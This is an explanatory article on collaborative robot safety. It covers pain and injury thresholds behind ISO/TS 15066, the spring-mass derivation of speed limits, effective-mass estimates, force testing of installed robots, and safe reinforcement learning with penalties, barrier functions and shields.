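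Researchers can hit a dummy as often as they like and measure how its head accelerates or how far its chest compresses. But a dummy doesn't bruise or feel pain, and its readings are useful only if researchers calculate the right quantity from them. DLR also ran tests on people to check that free blows carry a low risk, with impacts to the head, chest, shoulder and abdomen at up to 2.5 metres per second.

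### Pig claws, chicken legs and donated hands

Dummies are even less useful for studying sharp edges. ISO/TS 15066 has no limits for sharp contacts and rules them out. Haddadin and colleagues cite forensic data in which knives pierced bare skin at an average of about 77 newtons, roughly half the 140 newtons that ISO allows for clamping a hand. But robots handle screwdrivers and sheet metal, so someone has to judge what these would do to a worker's fingers.

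Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, ran 351 drop tests on pig dew claws, the small toes at the back of the foot, and 117 on chicken drumsticks, all from the food trade. A machine lifted a weight with electromagnets and dropped it onto the specimen at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The weight ended in a wedge, a sharp corner or a sheet 1.5 millimetres thick. The team then examined the skin and cut the specimen open to look for damage to muscle and bone.

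They needed two animals because each resembles a human hand in only some respects. The bones and soft tissue of a pig's toe are arranged much as in a finger, but slaughterhouses treat the skin with heat, which toughens it. Chicken skin gave the team a second reference for cuts, though chicken bones are hollow and break easily. With the sharp corner, the average forces differed by a factor of six or more:

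| Injury from the sharp corner | Pig dew claw | Chicken drumstick |
|---|---|---|
| Imprint in the skin | 197 N | 32 N |
| Cut in the skin | 496 N | 78 N |
| Damage to bone | 796 N | 95 N |

Pig bones seem to be a better stand-in for human bones than chicken bones are. The thin sheet damaged pig bones at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons, and earlier tests that clamped dead human fingers in car windows mostly broke them at 1,011 to 2,129 newtons. There is no such comparison with human data for skin, so a cautious designer would have to use the chicken figure. The team repeated each combination of weight, speed and shape only three times, too few for statistics.

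Kirschner and colleagues concluded that a robot can avoid causing open wounds and broken bones, even when a hand is trapped, if it moves at less than 0.5 metres per second, or up to 1 metre per second if it is light enough. They tested this with a real robot that carried a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second and then a circuit board at 0.2. It struck the bone of a pig claw against a wall 29 times and left imprints 21 times, but never cut the skin or damaged muscle or bone.

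A collision pushes a hand aside if it isn't trapped. To study such collisions, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, hung pig feet and dew claws from one pendulum and struck them with another 720 times. They gave the first pendulum two weights, to represent a lighter and a heavier arm behind the hand. Across all speeds up to 2 metres per second, the sharp corner cut the skin in 54% of tests with the lighter arm and 63% with the heavier one. Below 0.5 metres per second, only the sharp corner with the heavier arm cut the skin, in about 17% of tests. No bone broke right through, although some had in the drop tests.

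Other laboratories have tried to approximate a living person more closely. *Injury risk of interphalangeal and metacarpophalangeal joints under impact loading* reports impact tests on 21 donated human hands, followed by CT scans and dissection to identify joint damage. *A tool for the evaluation of human lower arm injury* presents a mechanical forearm that, in comparative tests with one volunteer, gave way under a blow much as a human arm does. The computer model in *Simulation of low-energy impacts on the human hand* (Sosa and Moure, 2023) predicted the peak force of a blow to within about 5% of the measured value. It was less consistent about fractures, because the areas of high predicted stress matched the observed breaks better in some cases than in others.

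Most of these surrogates are weakest at showing bruises, which matter most for ISO's choice because a bruise is likely to be the first injury after pain as force rises. Dead tissue doesn't bruise in a way that examiners can reliably see, and Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a bruise from no injury. The mechanical forearm can predict mild bruising, but only as well as its injury data allow. Estimates of the gap between pain and the first bruise therefore depend heavily on a few small studies of living people, such as the one with 22 volunteers.

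### What the 75th percentile means

Even if pain is the right line, someone still has to choose whose pain. Behrens and Pliske report that DGUV and ISO both use the third quartile, or 75th percentile, of the volunteers' pain thresholds. Three quarters of the volunteers had thresholds at or below that value, so about three quarters of similar people would already feel pain when a robot touches them at the limit.

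The Fraunhofer team's statistical model makes it possible to try other choices. For a blunt blow to the back of the hand, it gives

$$F(q)=e^{5.25}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{0.26}$$

where $F(q)$ is a force in newtons and $q$ is the share of people who feel pain at that force or less. The first factor, about 191, is the median threshold, because the bracket equals 1 when $q$ is one half. The exponent describes how widely people differ, and a larger exponent would spread the thresholds further apart. At $q=0.75$ the bracket is 3, and 3 to the power 0.26 is about 1.33, so the limit is about 254 newtons. At $q=0.10$ it's about 108.

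| Share of people who would feel pain | Force of a blow to the back of the hand |
|---|---|
| 10% | 108 N |
| 25% | 143 N |
| 50% | 191 N |
| 75% | 254 N |
| 81% | 280 N |

The last row is ISO's limit for a blow, 280 newtons, which is double its 140-newton limit for clamping. By this formula, about four in five people would feel pain at that force. But the model is based on only 40 volunteers, and the 95% confidence interval for the 75th percentile runs from 206 to 315 newtons. ISO's limit falls within that range, so for this part of the body the data don't show that the standard misses its 75th-percentile target.

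Choosing a lower percentile would make the robot slower. In the spring model the team used for its pendulum, the force of a blow is proportional to the speed of impact. A robot that had to stay below 108 newtons would therefore be limited to less than half the speed of one allowed 254 newtons.

The choice of percentile also affects how many people would be injured. If, for illustration, each person's injury threshold were exactly three times their pain threshold, someone whose pain starts at about 85 newtons would bruise at about 254, the 75th-percentile pain limit. By the formula, about 4% of people have pain thresholds that low or lower, so about 4% would be injured at that limit, and about 6% at ISO's 280 newtons. Even a threefold gap between pain and injury doesn't protect these people, because the limit is at least three times their pain threshold.

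### Who was missing from the samples

The percentile describes only people like those in the sample. The Fraunhofer team tested 68 men and 44 women. Most of the Mainz participants were also men, and the Korean groups included no women.

Women had lower thresholds at many parts of the body. The Fraunhofer team tested for a sex difference at 24 sites under four kinds of contact, and found a statistically significant one in 45 of the 96 cases. The team used the difference in its limits only where it was significant for at least two of the four kinds of contact. The back of the hand did not qualify, although the result for blunt blows there was barely significant. The team cites an estimate that a study needs at least 41 men and 41 women to have a 70% chance of detecting a sex difference. None of its groups was that large, so it may have missed some real differences.

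At body sites where men's and women's pain thresholds differ, the limit depends on the mix of men and women in the workforce. The team assumed that 70% of workers are men, noting that the real share of women in European manufacturing is below 30%. When a blunt surface clamps the breastbone, the modelled median pain threshold is 37 newtons for women and 70 for men. At the team's proposed limit of 80 newtons, about 61% of men and 93% of women would feel pain. At ISO's limit of 140 newtons, about 91% of men and 99% of women would. Only 13 women took part in that group, so the figures for women are rough, but a single limit set for a mostly male workforce clearly protects women less.

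Both German programmes recruited adults of roughly working age, up to 66 or 67, and no study tested children or people well past retirement. The standard also covers only working adults.

Many people with health problems work in factories, but the trials screened for illness. Han and colleagues excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma or various other chronic diseases. They tested volunteers who were fed and rested, and strongly recommended at least six hours of sleep the night before. They acknowledge that real workers' condition will vary. A tired or ill worker may feel pain sooner. Someone whose diabetes has damaged the nerves in a hand may feel it later or not at all, and so may be injured before feeling pain.

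### Too slow, or too painful?

Complaints that robot limits are too strict predate ISO/TS 15066. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 let people and robots work together if the robot stayed below 0.25 metres per second, 80 watts of power or 150 newtons of force. Haddadin and colleagues objected that these numbers had no basis in injury research and that people could tolerate much harder blunt blows. Later limits were based on the pain measurements, but they are still low. The Fraunhofer team itself expects them to make robots slow, and has called for a discussion about adding limits based on the start of injury.

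Han and colleagues suggest moving the line to the most pain a person can bear. On the back of the non-dominant hand, three quarters of their volunteers had first felt pain by 96 newtons of clamping force, and three quarters had reached the most they could bear by 460. Very few volunteers had even minor bruises afterwards, so the team argues that robots could work faster at little extra risk. Kirschner and colleagues make the narrower point that limits based on data from trapped hands can be too strict where a hand is free to move away.

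Defenders of the pain limit can reply that the evidence for moving it is limited. Han and colleagues tested healthy men in their twenties who had agreed to be hurt and controlled when it stopped. The study also defines pain onset as a level after which a person would use the robot again, and maximum bearable pain as a level that makes people avoid it. DLR's own results also weaken its complaint. Blunt blows to a head that is free to move may be less dangerous than people feared, but the same tests showed that facial bones can break at moderate speeds and that clamping can be fatal.

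A limit based on injury also wouldn't necessarily be three times as high. If injury did start at three times each person's pain threshold and ISO tripled its back-of-hand limit of 254 newtons, three quarters of people would be injured at the new limit. A standard that forbids injury would have to use a much lower percentile. The 25th percentile, which Behrens and colleagues used for their comparison, would give a limit of about 430 newtons, or 1.7 times the pain limit, and a quarter of people would still be injured at it.

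The opposite complaint is that the percentile puts a limit meant to prevent pain at a force that hurts most people. The usual answer is that the pain is slight, the contact is accidental and rare, and other precautions come first. This is reasonable for someone near the middle of the range, whose threshold is 191 newtons when the limit is 254. It's less convincing for the tenth of people whose thresholds are at or below 108 newtons, since a blow at the limit has at least about 2.4 times the force that first hurts them.

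Lower limits could also reduce safety. Behrens and Pliske point out that people are sometimes tempted to bypass the guards around a robot, and that a robot without a fence removes the temptation. If the limits made such robots too slow to be worth buying, some firms would presumably go back to faster machines behind fences. None of these studies measured how often that would happen or how many injuries it would cause.

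A limit can be well below what injures most people and still hurt most of them, so both complaints can be true of the same limit. More volunteers would narrow the range around 254 newtons, and more injury studies would show whether the factor of three holds for women, for older workers and for other parts of the body. Neither would determine how many people a robot may hurt slightly so that it can work faster. The question is open again. According to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, work began in June 2025 on a new ISO document, 15066-1, on biomechanical thresholds and data.

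## How does a pain threshold become a speed limit for a robot?

A robot's controller sets how fast the arm moves, but the force of a blow also depends on what the arm hits. ISO allows a blow of up to 280 newtons to the back of the hand, a limit that comes from the tests on volunteers. Before a controller can use that limit, someone has to work out from mechanics which speeds keep the force below it.

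### Two masses and a spring

ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them, and Zanella and colleagues set out the steps. One mass is the robot's effective mass, $m_R$, the mass it brings to the collision in the direction of contact. The other, $m_H$, is the effective mass of the body part. The spring represents skin and flesh, and its stiffness $k$ is the force per metre of compression.

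Suppose the hand is at rest and the robot arrives at speed $v$. The spring keeps shortening as long as the robot moves faster than the hand. The force therefore peaks at the moment when both move at the same speed, $v_*$. The model has no outside forces, so the total momentum stays the same:

$$m_R\,v=(m_R+m_H)\,v_*$$

The energy of motion has fallen in the meantime. Substituting $v_*$ from the first equation gives the size of the drop:

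$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2-\tfrac12(m_R+m_H)\,v_*^2=\tfrac12\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2$$

This energy is now in the spring. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ holds an energy of $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal at the highest permissible force, $F_{\max}$, gives the speed limit:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}$$

The last form of this equation in the review by Zanella and colleagues has a misprint. It should end in $\sqrt{2U}$, where $U$ is the energy in the spring. The spring formula for Fraunhofer's pendulum covers the special case where the body part can't move.

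ISO's derivation assumes that the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't need this assumption, because any bounce comes after the force has peaked.

### One hand, several speeds

Take a robot arm whose moving parts weigh 16 kilograms and which carries a load of 2 kilograms. ISO estimates the effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, which makes 10 kilograms. For the hand, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, quote the specification's values of 0.6 kilograms and 75,000 newtons per metre. If the hand is free to move, the limit is

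$$v_{\max}=\frac{280}{\sqrt{75{,}000}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{0.6}}\approx 1.36\ \text{m/s},$$

about the speed of a brisk walk. A hand clamped against a table can't recoil, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite and the term $1/m_H$ disappears. With the clamping limit of 140 newtons, the robot may move at only 0.16 metres per second.

The lower force limit explains a factor of two in this difference. The remaining factor, about 4.2, arises because a clamped hand can't move away. At 1.36 metres per second the robot has about 9.2 joules of energy. A free hand absorbs only 0.5 joules of this in its tissue before it is moving along with the robot, while a clamped hand has to absorb all of it.

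Small differences in how an engineer reads the standard therefore change the answer a great deal:

| What the engineer assumes about the hand | Force limit | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Free, mass 0.6 kg | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Free, but with the mass of a whole arm, 5.6 kg | 280 N | 0.54 m/s |
| Clamped, but still with a mass of 0.6 kg | 140 N | 0.68 m/s |
| Clamped, and the robot springs back at once | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |
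| Clamped, and the robot keeps pressing | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |

The 5.6 kilograms come from Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2026), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*. They had a robot hit hanging buckets of stones that weighed as much as an average arm, but combined that mass with the stiffness and force limits for the back of the hand. The standard's value for a hand alone is 0.6 kilograms. How much of the arm's mass contributes to a collision with the hand depends on posture.

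The speed of 0.68 metres per second is more worrying. ISO's specification halves the permissible force for clamping but, as Zanella and colleagues note, doesn't change the masses in the model. An engineer who follows it literally gets this speed, which is more than four times too high for a hand that can't move. By the formula, a robot moving that fast would press on the hand with almost 590 newtons.

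The permitted speeds of 0.32 and 0.16 differ because of a gap in ISO/TS 15066's definitions. Kirschner and colleagues found that the standard describes quasi-static contact on one page as contact with a body part that can't recoil, and on another adds that the force must last. Many robots spring back as soon as they sense a collision, so their contact with a clamped hand is brief and fits neither of ISO's two types. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) classifies such a blow as transient, which doubles the permitted speed.

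The robot's mass has little effect on the speed limit if the hand is free to move. Doubling the robot's effective mass from 10 to 20 kilograms lowers the limit only from 1.36 to 1.34 metres per second, because the formula depends mostly on the hand's small mass. If the hand is clamped, the same change cuts the permitted speed by 29%. DLR's crash tests with free and clamped heads showed the same pattern.

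Nobody had to be hit by this robot to set these speeds. The formula extends the volunteers' results to an arm of any weight, even one that nobody has built yet. If the model is right, this avoids a lot of harm.

### How far to trust the inputs

Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, reanalysed Fraunhofer's recordings by plotting force against how far the tissue compressed. The curves typically start flat and then rise in a nearly straight line, unlike those of a simple spring. If $k$ describes the straight part, the spring model is cautious, because it leaves out the energy that the tissue absorbs during the soft start.

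The value of $k$ is less certain. ISO took its stiffness values from a literature survey, and Behrens and Zimmermann say nobody had verified them by experiment. Force grows with the square root of stiffness, so tissue 25% stiffer than assumed raises the force by only about 12%. Still, they warn that testing robots with new pain limits and the old stiffness values would give incorrect results and could put workers' health at risk. They also got flatter curves when the plunger moved slowly, so a single stiffness probably can't describe both a blow and a slow squeeze.

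The speed limit also depends on contact area. According to Zanella and colleagues, doubling the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres lets a robot move twice as fast. But for clamping the back of the non-dominant hand, ISO allows 190 N/cm² and 140 newtons, so if the pressure is even, the force limit is already the stricter of the two above about 0.74 square centimetres. The speeds they calculate for the hand correspond to a blow of about 400 newtons, so they seem to have applied only the pressure limit.

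If a sharp edge of the gripper touches only a quarter of a square centimetre of skin, the pressure limit allows 47.5 newtons. Our 10-kilogram robot would then have to slow to about 5 centimetres per second wherever it might clamp a hand.

ISO's doubling of the limits for short contacts, which doesn't apply to the skull, forehead and face, fits some body parts better than others. These are the ratios of blow limit to clamping limit, by force, that Behrens and Pliske propose:

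| Body part | Blow limit ÷ clamping limit |
|---|---|
| Temple | 1.1 |
| Breastbone | 1.2 |
| Thigh muscle | 1.4 |
| Back of the hand, non-dominant | 1.8 |
| Back of the hand, dominant | 2.1 |
| End joint of the forefinger, dominant | 2.8 |

ISO's factor of two is about right for the hand. Fraunhofer's limit of 250 newtons for a blow to the non-dominant hand would lower the speed in the worked case from 1.36 to 1.21 metres per second. Doubling is too generous for the thigh, where the factor of 1.4 would make the robot 30% slower if the clamping limit stayed the same.

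The disputed Mainz pressures also lead to an implausible result here. At the abdomen, a table that combines them with Fraunhofer's results for blows would permit 140 N/cm² for lasting pressure but only 50 N/cm² for a short blow, although people should tolerate more pressure when it is brief. With Fraunhofer's own clamping data, the limit for a short blow is always higher, at 1.2 to 4.7 times the limit for lasting pressure.

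### Where the robot's mass is

ISO uses the same estimate of the robot's effective mass for every arm position and direction of motion. This can't be right, because the effective mass changes as the arm folds and stretches. The arm is like a chain of hinged doors. A uniform door pushed at the handle resists like a free object with a third of the door's mass, but when pushed halfway to the hinges, it resists like one a third heavier than the whole door.

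The roboticist Oussama Khatib worked out how to calculate it:

$$m_{u}=\frac{1}{u^{\mathsf T}\,J\,M^{-1}J^{\mathsf T}\,u}$$

- $u$ is the direction of the contact.
- $M$ is a matrix that describes the arm's inertia as its joints feel it.
- $J$, the Jacobian, translates movements of the joints into movement of the point that hits the person.

Both matrices depend on the arm's pose. For an arm made by Franka Emika, Kirschner and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 2.9 kilograms in their test position, while ISO's estimate is 5.5. In some other poses, the true effective mass is larger than ISO's constant, so the permitted speed is too high.

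Zanella and colleagues estimated how much the simplifications slow a Franka arm. Using ISO's constant mass reduces the average permitted speed to 57% for a blow to the chest, but only to 90% for a blow to a free hand. If the robot must also allow for clamping, the figure for the hand drops to 14%. A robot that can't tell which body part is in its way has to assume it will hit the face, and may move at only 0.10 to 0.15 metres per second.

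### Predicted and measured forces

A more exact mass doesn't necessarily give a safer speed. Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial robots into a measuring device that stood in for a clamped hand. They chose speeds that should have produced 280 newtons according to the formula, using ISO's mass estimate. Each robot hit the device at two distances from its base:

| Robot | Force nearer the base | Force farther out |
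|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika | 289 N | 228 N |
| Universal Robots UR10e | 316 N | 230 N |
| KUKA LBR iiwa 14 | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 427 N | 292 N |

With the more exact mass for the Franka arm, the formula allowed a higher speed, and the forces rose to 413 and 347 newtons. When the device was set up to represent a person's back, the calculation was too cautious by more than 100 newtons every time.

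One reason is that the two-mass model leaves out the robot's motors. A real robot keeps driving forward until it senses the collision and its brakes take effect, and then it may pull back. Kirschner and colleagues think a usable model would need to include the robot's sensitivity to contact and its braking distance, and they recommend measuring instead.

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured 934 impacts with two robots and also found that the force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another. It decreased with distance from the base and height above the table. The UR10e bounced back after each impact, while the KUKA arm kept oscillating against the measuring device. Changing the KUKA's safety setting altered the forces by about 5%.

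They then fitted an equation that predicts force from distance, height and speed. The fit needed measurements at only 27 combinations of position and speed for each robot, and its worst underestimate was about 4% for the UR10e and 9% for the KUKA. They suggest adding 10% to every prediction for safety. At a spot 0.8 metres out and 0.4 metres up, the UR10e could move at 0.16 metres per second within the clamping limit, while ISO's formula gives 0.13. If its bounce means that the limit for short contacts applies, it could move at 0.36. The equation holds only for the robot, part of the arm and direction of movement that were measured, so each new application needs its own measurements.

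*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) concludes that guarantees of contact safety depend on the models of contact and injury used to make them.

### From mass and shape straight to speed

Sami Haddadin's group proposed basing the calculation on the robot's mass, speed and shape, which can be known in advance, instead of on force, which also depends on the person. *On Making Robots Understand Safety* (Haddadin, Haddadin and colleagues, 2012) related mass, speed and shape directly to injuries described in medical terms.

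To build such a map, experimenters strike tissue with an object of known shape, varying its mass and speed, and record which blows cause injury. For each shape, they draw a curve that gives the highest acceptable speed for every mass. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) describes how a robot uses the curve. The robot calculates its effective mass in its current pose, looks up the safe speed for that mass and the curvature of the part that might hit someone, and slows down if the task would have it move faster. The method needs no value for tissue stiffness or the mass of the hand, because the injury data already reflect how tissue responds to a blow.

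The pig-foot collisions by Kirschner and colleagues provide data of this kind for robots with effective masses of 3 to 9 kilograms. At speeds below 1 metre per second, the sharp corner cut the skin in 25% of tests with the lighter arm behind the hand and 32% with the heavier one. The thin sheet cut it in about 6% with either arm, and the wedge in none with the lighter arm and 8% with the heavier, a comparison that ISO's formula can't produce.

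An injury map covers only the shapes and tissues that someone has tested, so it may not cover a new tool that the robot picks up. It still depends on the effective mass, and tests with a dropped weight don't reproduce the continued push of a robot's motors. The existing maps also set their limits at injury, usually in dead animal tissue, but the method doesn't require this. Fraunhofer's pendulum tests recorded the speed at which blows of a known weight and shape began to hurt living people, so those results could probably be used to start a pain map.

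### Checking an installed robot

However the speed is chosen, someone normally has to measure the force and pressure it produces on contact. The measuring instrument stands in for a body part. It has a spring with a force sensor, a soft pad in place of flesh and a film that records pressure. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives the spring rate for each part of the body, from 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen to 75 for the hand and 150 for the skull. If the robot can't reach the head or neck, the spring rated at 75 newtons per millimetre may be enough for every test, because changing the springs made little difference in practice.

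The risk assessment determines which contacts to test. The tester fixes the instrument where a hand might be, lets the robot run into it, and samples the signal at least 1,000 times a second. For clamping, the lasting force must stay below the clamping limit and any initial peak below the limit for short contacts. The robot fails if either force or pressure is too high. The usual remedy for excessive force is to slow the robot down. If the pressure remains too high, the designer has to add padding or round off the part.

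The tester must also switch off any limit on speed or force that isn't a certified safety function, or assume the worst case. Otherwise the robot might pass because of a setting that could fail or that anyone could change.

DGUV wants the instrument fixed even when it represents a hand that is free to move, which makes the results repeatable but the test very cautious. In the worked case, a robot moving at 1.36 metres per second would press a free hand with 280 newtons, but the same formula gives almost 1,180 newtons for a fixed spring. To pass with the instrument fixed, the robot would have to slow to about 0.32 metres per second. The research project COVR (2021) published a test protocol for an arm that hits a fixed object, and it has another for body parts that can move freely.

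For years, testers had no common ISO method. Sirris, a Belgian technology centre, explains that ISO/TS 15066 contained limits and calculations but no specific guidance on testing, so Denmark proposed a separate document. The resulting document, ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), covers how to design and calibrate the instrument and how to choose contact points. IFA, DGUV's institute for occupational safety, also publishes a table for converting readings when the instrument's spring doesn't match the stiffness of the body part.

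Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a safe speed by measurement for one contact point and one body part. Three points and two body parts would take more than five hours. A firm that changes its robot's task every week might lose a working day each time, which defeats much of the purpose of a flexible robot. Yet DGUV lists a changed program or a changed part, along with worn joints and brakes, among the reasons forces may have changed, and it calls for an inspection every year in any case.

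### Humanoids

Humanoid robots are harder to fit into this scheme, and published measurements comparing their contact forces with ISO's limits are hard to find. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) has a chapter on the unique risks of humanoids, but it concerns standards that still have to be developed.

A tester could hold the same spring and pressure film in front of a humanoid's hand, but choosing the speed beforehand would be harder. When a 60-kilogram humanoid walks, its whole body moves, so ISO's estimate gives an effective mass of 30 kilograms. Wherever the robot might clamp someone's hand, that limits it to 0.09 metres per second, which is too slow for any useful walking robot. The mass estimate is probably far too high for a blow from the forearm alone and may be too low when the torso leans in behind the arm. Khatib's formula could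 distinguish these cases, but using it would require a model of the entire body and of how the feet meet the floor.

Limiting how fast a humanoid robot moves its arms does not prevent it from falling on someone. An arm bolted to a table can stop and stay in place, but a robot on two legs may topple if its motors lose power. When a rigid pole 1.6 metres tall topples, its top hits the ground at almost 7 metres per second, more than forty times the speed that the worked case allows near a clamped hand.

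## How can a robot learn near people without crossing a known limit?

Even when engineers know how fast a robot may move near a hand, they still have to keep it below that speed while it learns. They can penalize unsafe movements or block them with a safety filter. Most also start the robot's learning in a simulator.

### Taking points away

The simplest approach is to subtract reward for hard contact. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm to take small objects, such as screws, from an open palm. The gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand, so the aim was to touch it gently. The arm received 500 points for reaching the object. In the final version of the reward, it also gained 2 points for every newton the contact force was below 50 newtons, and lost 2 for every newton above. Leaving out some smaller terms, a touch of 10 newtons earned 580 points,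 while a blow of 200 newtons still earned 200, so the blow would be the highest-scoring movement the arm knew until it happened to find a gentler one.

Mulkana and colleagues compared several versions of the reward by testing the trained arm over 1,000 simulated handovers. When the reward ignored force, the arm exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of them. Adding a force term reduced this to 13%, and the final version, which also favoured smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand, reduced it to 0.2%. Nothing prevented hard blows during training, but no person took part at that stage. The "hand" was a flat plate weighing half a kilogram in a physics simulator.

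The size of a penalty is also hard to get right. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave a simulated robot a separate safety layer and subtracted points each time the layer intervened. A penalty of 0.01 didn't change how often the layer intervened. At 0.1, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance on the task collapsed.

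Constrained learning algorithms can adjust the penalty automatically, raising it when the average level of violations is above a cap and lowering it when it is below. Thumm and colleagues point out that this still does not guarantee how the trained robot will behave, and that most implementations set the cap above zero, which allows some violations. In the handover task, two such algorithms completed 33% and 56% of handovers, compared with 87% for the hand-tuned reward.

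A safety filter stops a dangerous command whatever the command would have earned, but it needs a rule that identifies dangerous commands.

### Keeping a distance

The easiest rule to state concerns distance. In speed and separation monitoring, one of ISO's four modes of collaborative operation, the robot must come to rest before a person can reach it. ISO calculates the necessary gap, the protective separation distance, by adding up how far the person and the robot could travel in the meantime:

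$$S=v_h\,(T_r+T_s)+v_r\,T_r+B+C$$

- $v_h$ is the speed of the person towards the robot, and $v_r$ the speed of the robot towards the person.
- $T_r$ is the time the system needs to react, and $T_s$ the time the robot then needs to stop.
- $B$ is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- $C$ stands for margins, which allow for errors in locating the person and the robot and for a hand that reaches in before the sensors detect it.

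Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot stops in another 0.3. The person covers 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and, if it slows down evenly, another 0.15 while braking. With margins of 0.2 metres, the total is about 1.1 metres. Other assumptions change it considerably:

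| What changes | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.09 m |
| A hand approaches at 2.0 m/s | 1.25 m |
| The system takes 0.3 s to react | 1.61 m |
| The robot moves at 0.25 m/s, with the same braking | 0.51 m |

The calculation fails if the person moves faster than assumed. Someone running at 3 metres per second from 1.09 metres away reaches the robot in just under 0.3 seconds, while it is still moving at nearly 0.4 metres per second.

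Factories usually apply the rule with a light curtain, as Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. Beams surround the workspace, and the robot stops when someone breaks one. While nobody is near, a learning robot may try any movement that doesn't damage itself or its surroundings. But someone who works at the same table is almost always closer than 1.1 metres, so the robot would stand still for most of the shift and gather very little experience. It could never learn to hand anything over.

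### The smallest correction

A control barrier function lets the robot come closer but makes it slow down on the way. It is a formula $h(x)$ that turns the state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings into a single number, which is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a robot near a hand, $h$ could be the gap between them minus a margin of 10 centimetres. In the version for separate time steps, every action has to satisfy

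$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(x_k),$$

where $\eta$, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, is the share of the remaining room that the robot may use up in one step. If $h$ starts out positive, it can never become negative. The filter takes the action $a_L$ that the learner proposes and looks for the nearest action that meets this condition:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a-a_L\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_k)$$

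Suppose the controller acts ten times a second and $\eta$ is 0.2. With 50 centimetres to spare, the robot may close 10 centimetres in one step, which is 1 metre per second. If the learner commands 0.6 metres per second, the filter changes nothing. With 10 centimetres to spare, the robot may close only 2 centimetres in one step, so the filter cuts the same command to 0.2 metres per second. The filter doesn't change a command to back away.

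To check the condition, the filter has to predict the next state, so it needs a model of how the robot responds and what the hand will do. The example assumes the hand stays still. If the hand approaches faster than the robot can retreat, there may be no action that meets the condition.

Mulkana and colleagues added a filter of this kind to their trained arm, with energy in place of distance:

$$h=E_{\max}-\tfrac12 m v^2$$

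Mulkana and colleagues set the energy limit $E_{\max}$ at 0.30 joules and the mass $m$ at 0.93 kilograms, which gives a top speed of 0.80 metres per second. If the learner commands a higher speed, the filter reduces it and keeps the direction. The two-mass model behind ISO's speed limits, with ISO's values for the hand, gives a contact force at 0.80 metres per second of about 133 newtons if the hand is free and 212 if it is clamped. Both exceed the 50 newtons that Mulkana and colleagues argue the filter guarantees as an upper bound. The arm would add to the force, because 0.93 kilograms is roughly the mass of the gripper alone.

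A barrier condition can also serve as a penalty. In *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a walking robot with an algorithm that doesn't use a model of the robot's dynamics, so they chose not to filter its actions. Instead, whenever an action seemed likely to break the barrier condition, they added the shortfall to a penalty that training was meant to keep low. The robot learned to steer around obstacles, and the policy then worked on real hardware. But the condition applied only during training, so it doesn't correct the finished robot's bad steps.

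### A stop that is always available

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a filter, called a shield, that accounts for everywhere a person could move rather than predicting where they will go. It assumes that each part of the body can move at up to 2 metres per second, calculates everywhere that part could be by a given moment, and compares this region with the space the robot will occupy. If the two don't overlap, contact is impossible.

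The learner chooses a new target position for the joints up to five times a second or so, while the shield runs 250 times a second. In simplified form, it repeats the same routine each time:

1. Plan the next small movement towards the learner's target.
2. Add an emergency stop that begins where this movement ends.
3. Check that nobody could reach the robot at any moment before the stop is complete.
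4. If the check succeeds, make the movement. If it fails, carry out the last emergency stop that passed.

The robot starts at rest and moves only when it has a stop that has already passed the check, so it can't get into a position from which it would stop too late. This holds however little the learner knows. The first 5,000 training actions were random, and the shield covered them just as well as the later ones. The emergency stop brakes the joints up to five times as hard as normal movement does, but stopping from full speed still takes at least 0.2 seconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in that time.

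Thumm and Althoff tested the shield on a simulated six-joint robot mounted on a table. The person was a motion-capture recording of someone who walks up to the table and works with a wrench. To keep the robot from memorising the recording, they shifted the recording's position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and varied its start time by up to a second. The recording couldn't react to the robot.

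In the first experiment, the robot had to reach random positions. Without the shield, it collided with the person in about 20% of episodes, which would be around 1,200 collisions over 6,000 training episodes. With the shield, it never hit the person while moving. Both versions eventually reached about 65% of their targets, although the unshielded robot learned slightly faster.

In the second experiment, the person blocked the direct path to the target. The unshielded robot collided in almost every episode during the first half of training, and in about a quarter of later episodes. It never learned to reach the target, because each collision ended the episode before the robot could find a way round. The bound made it possible for the shielded robot to learn to go round the person.

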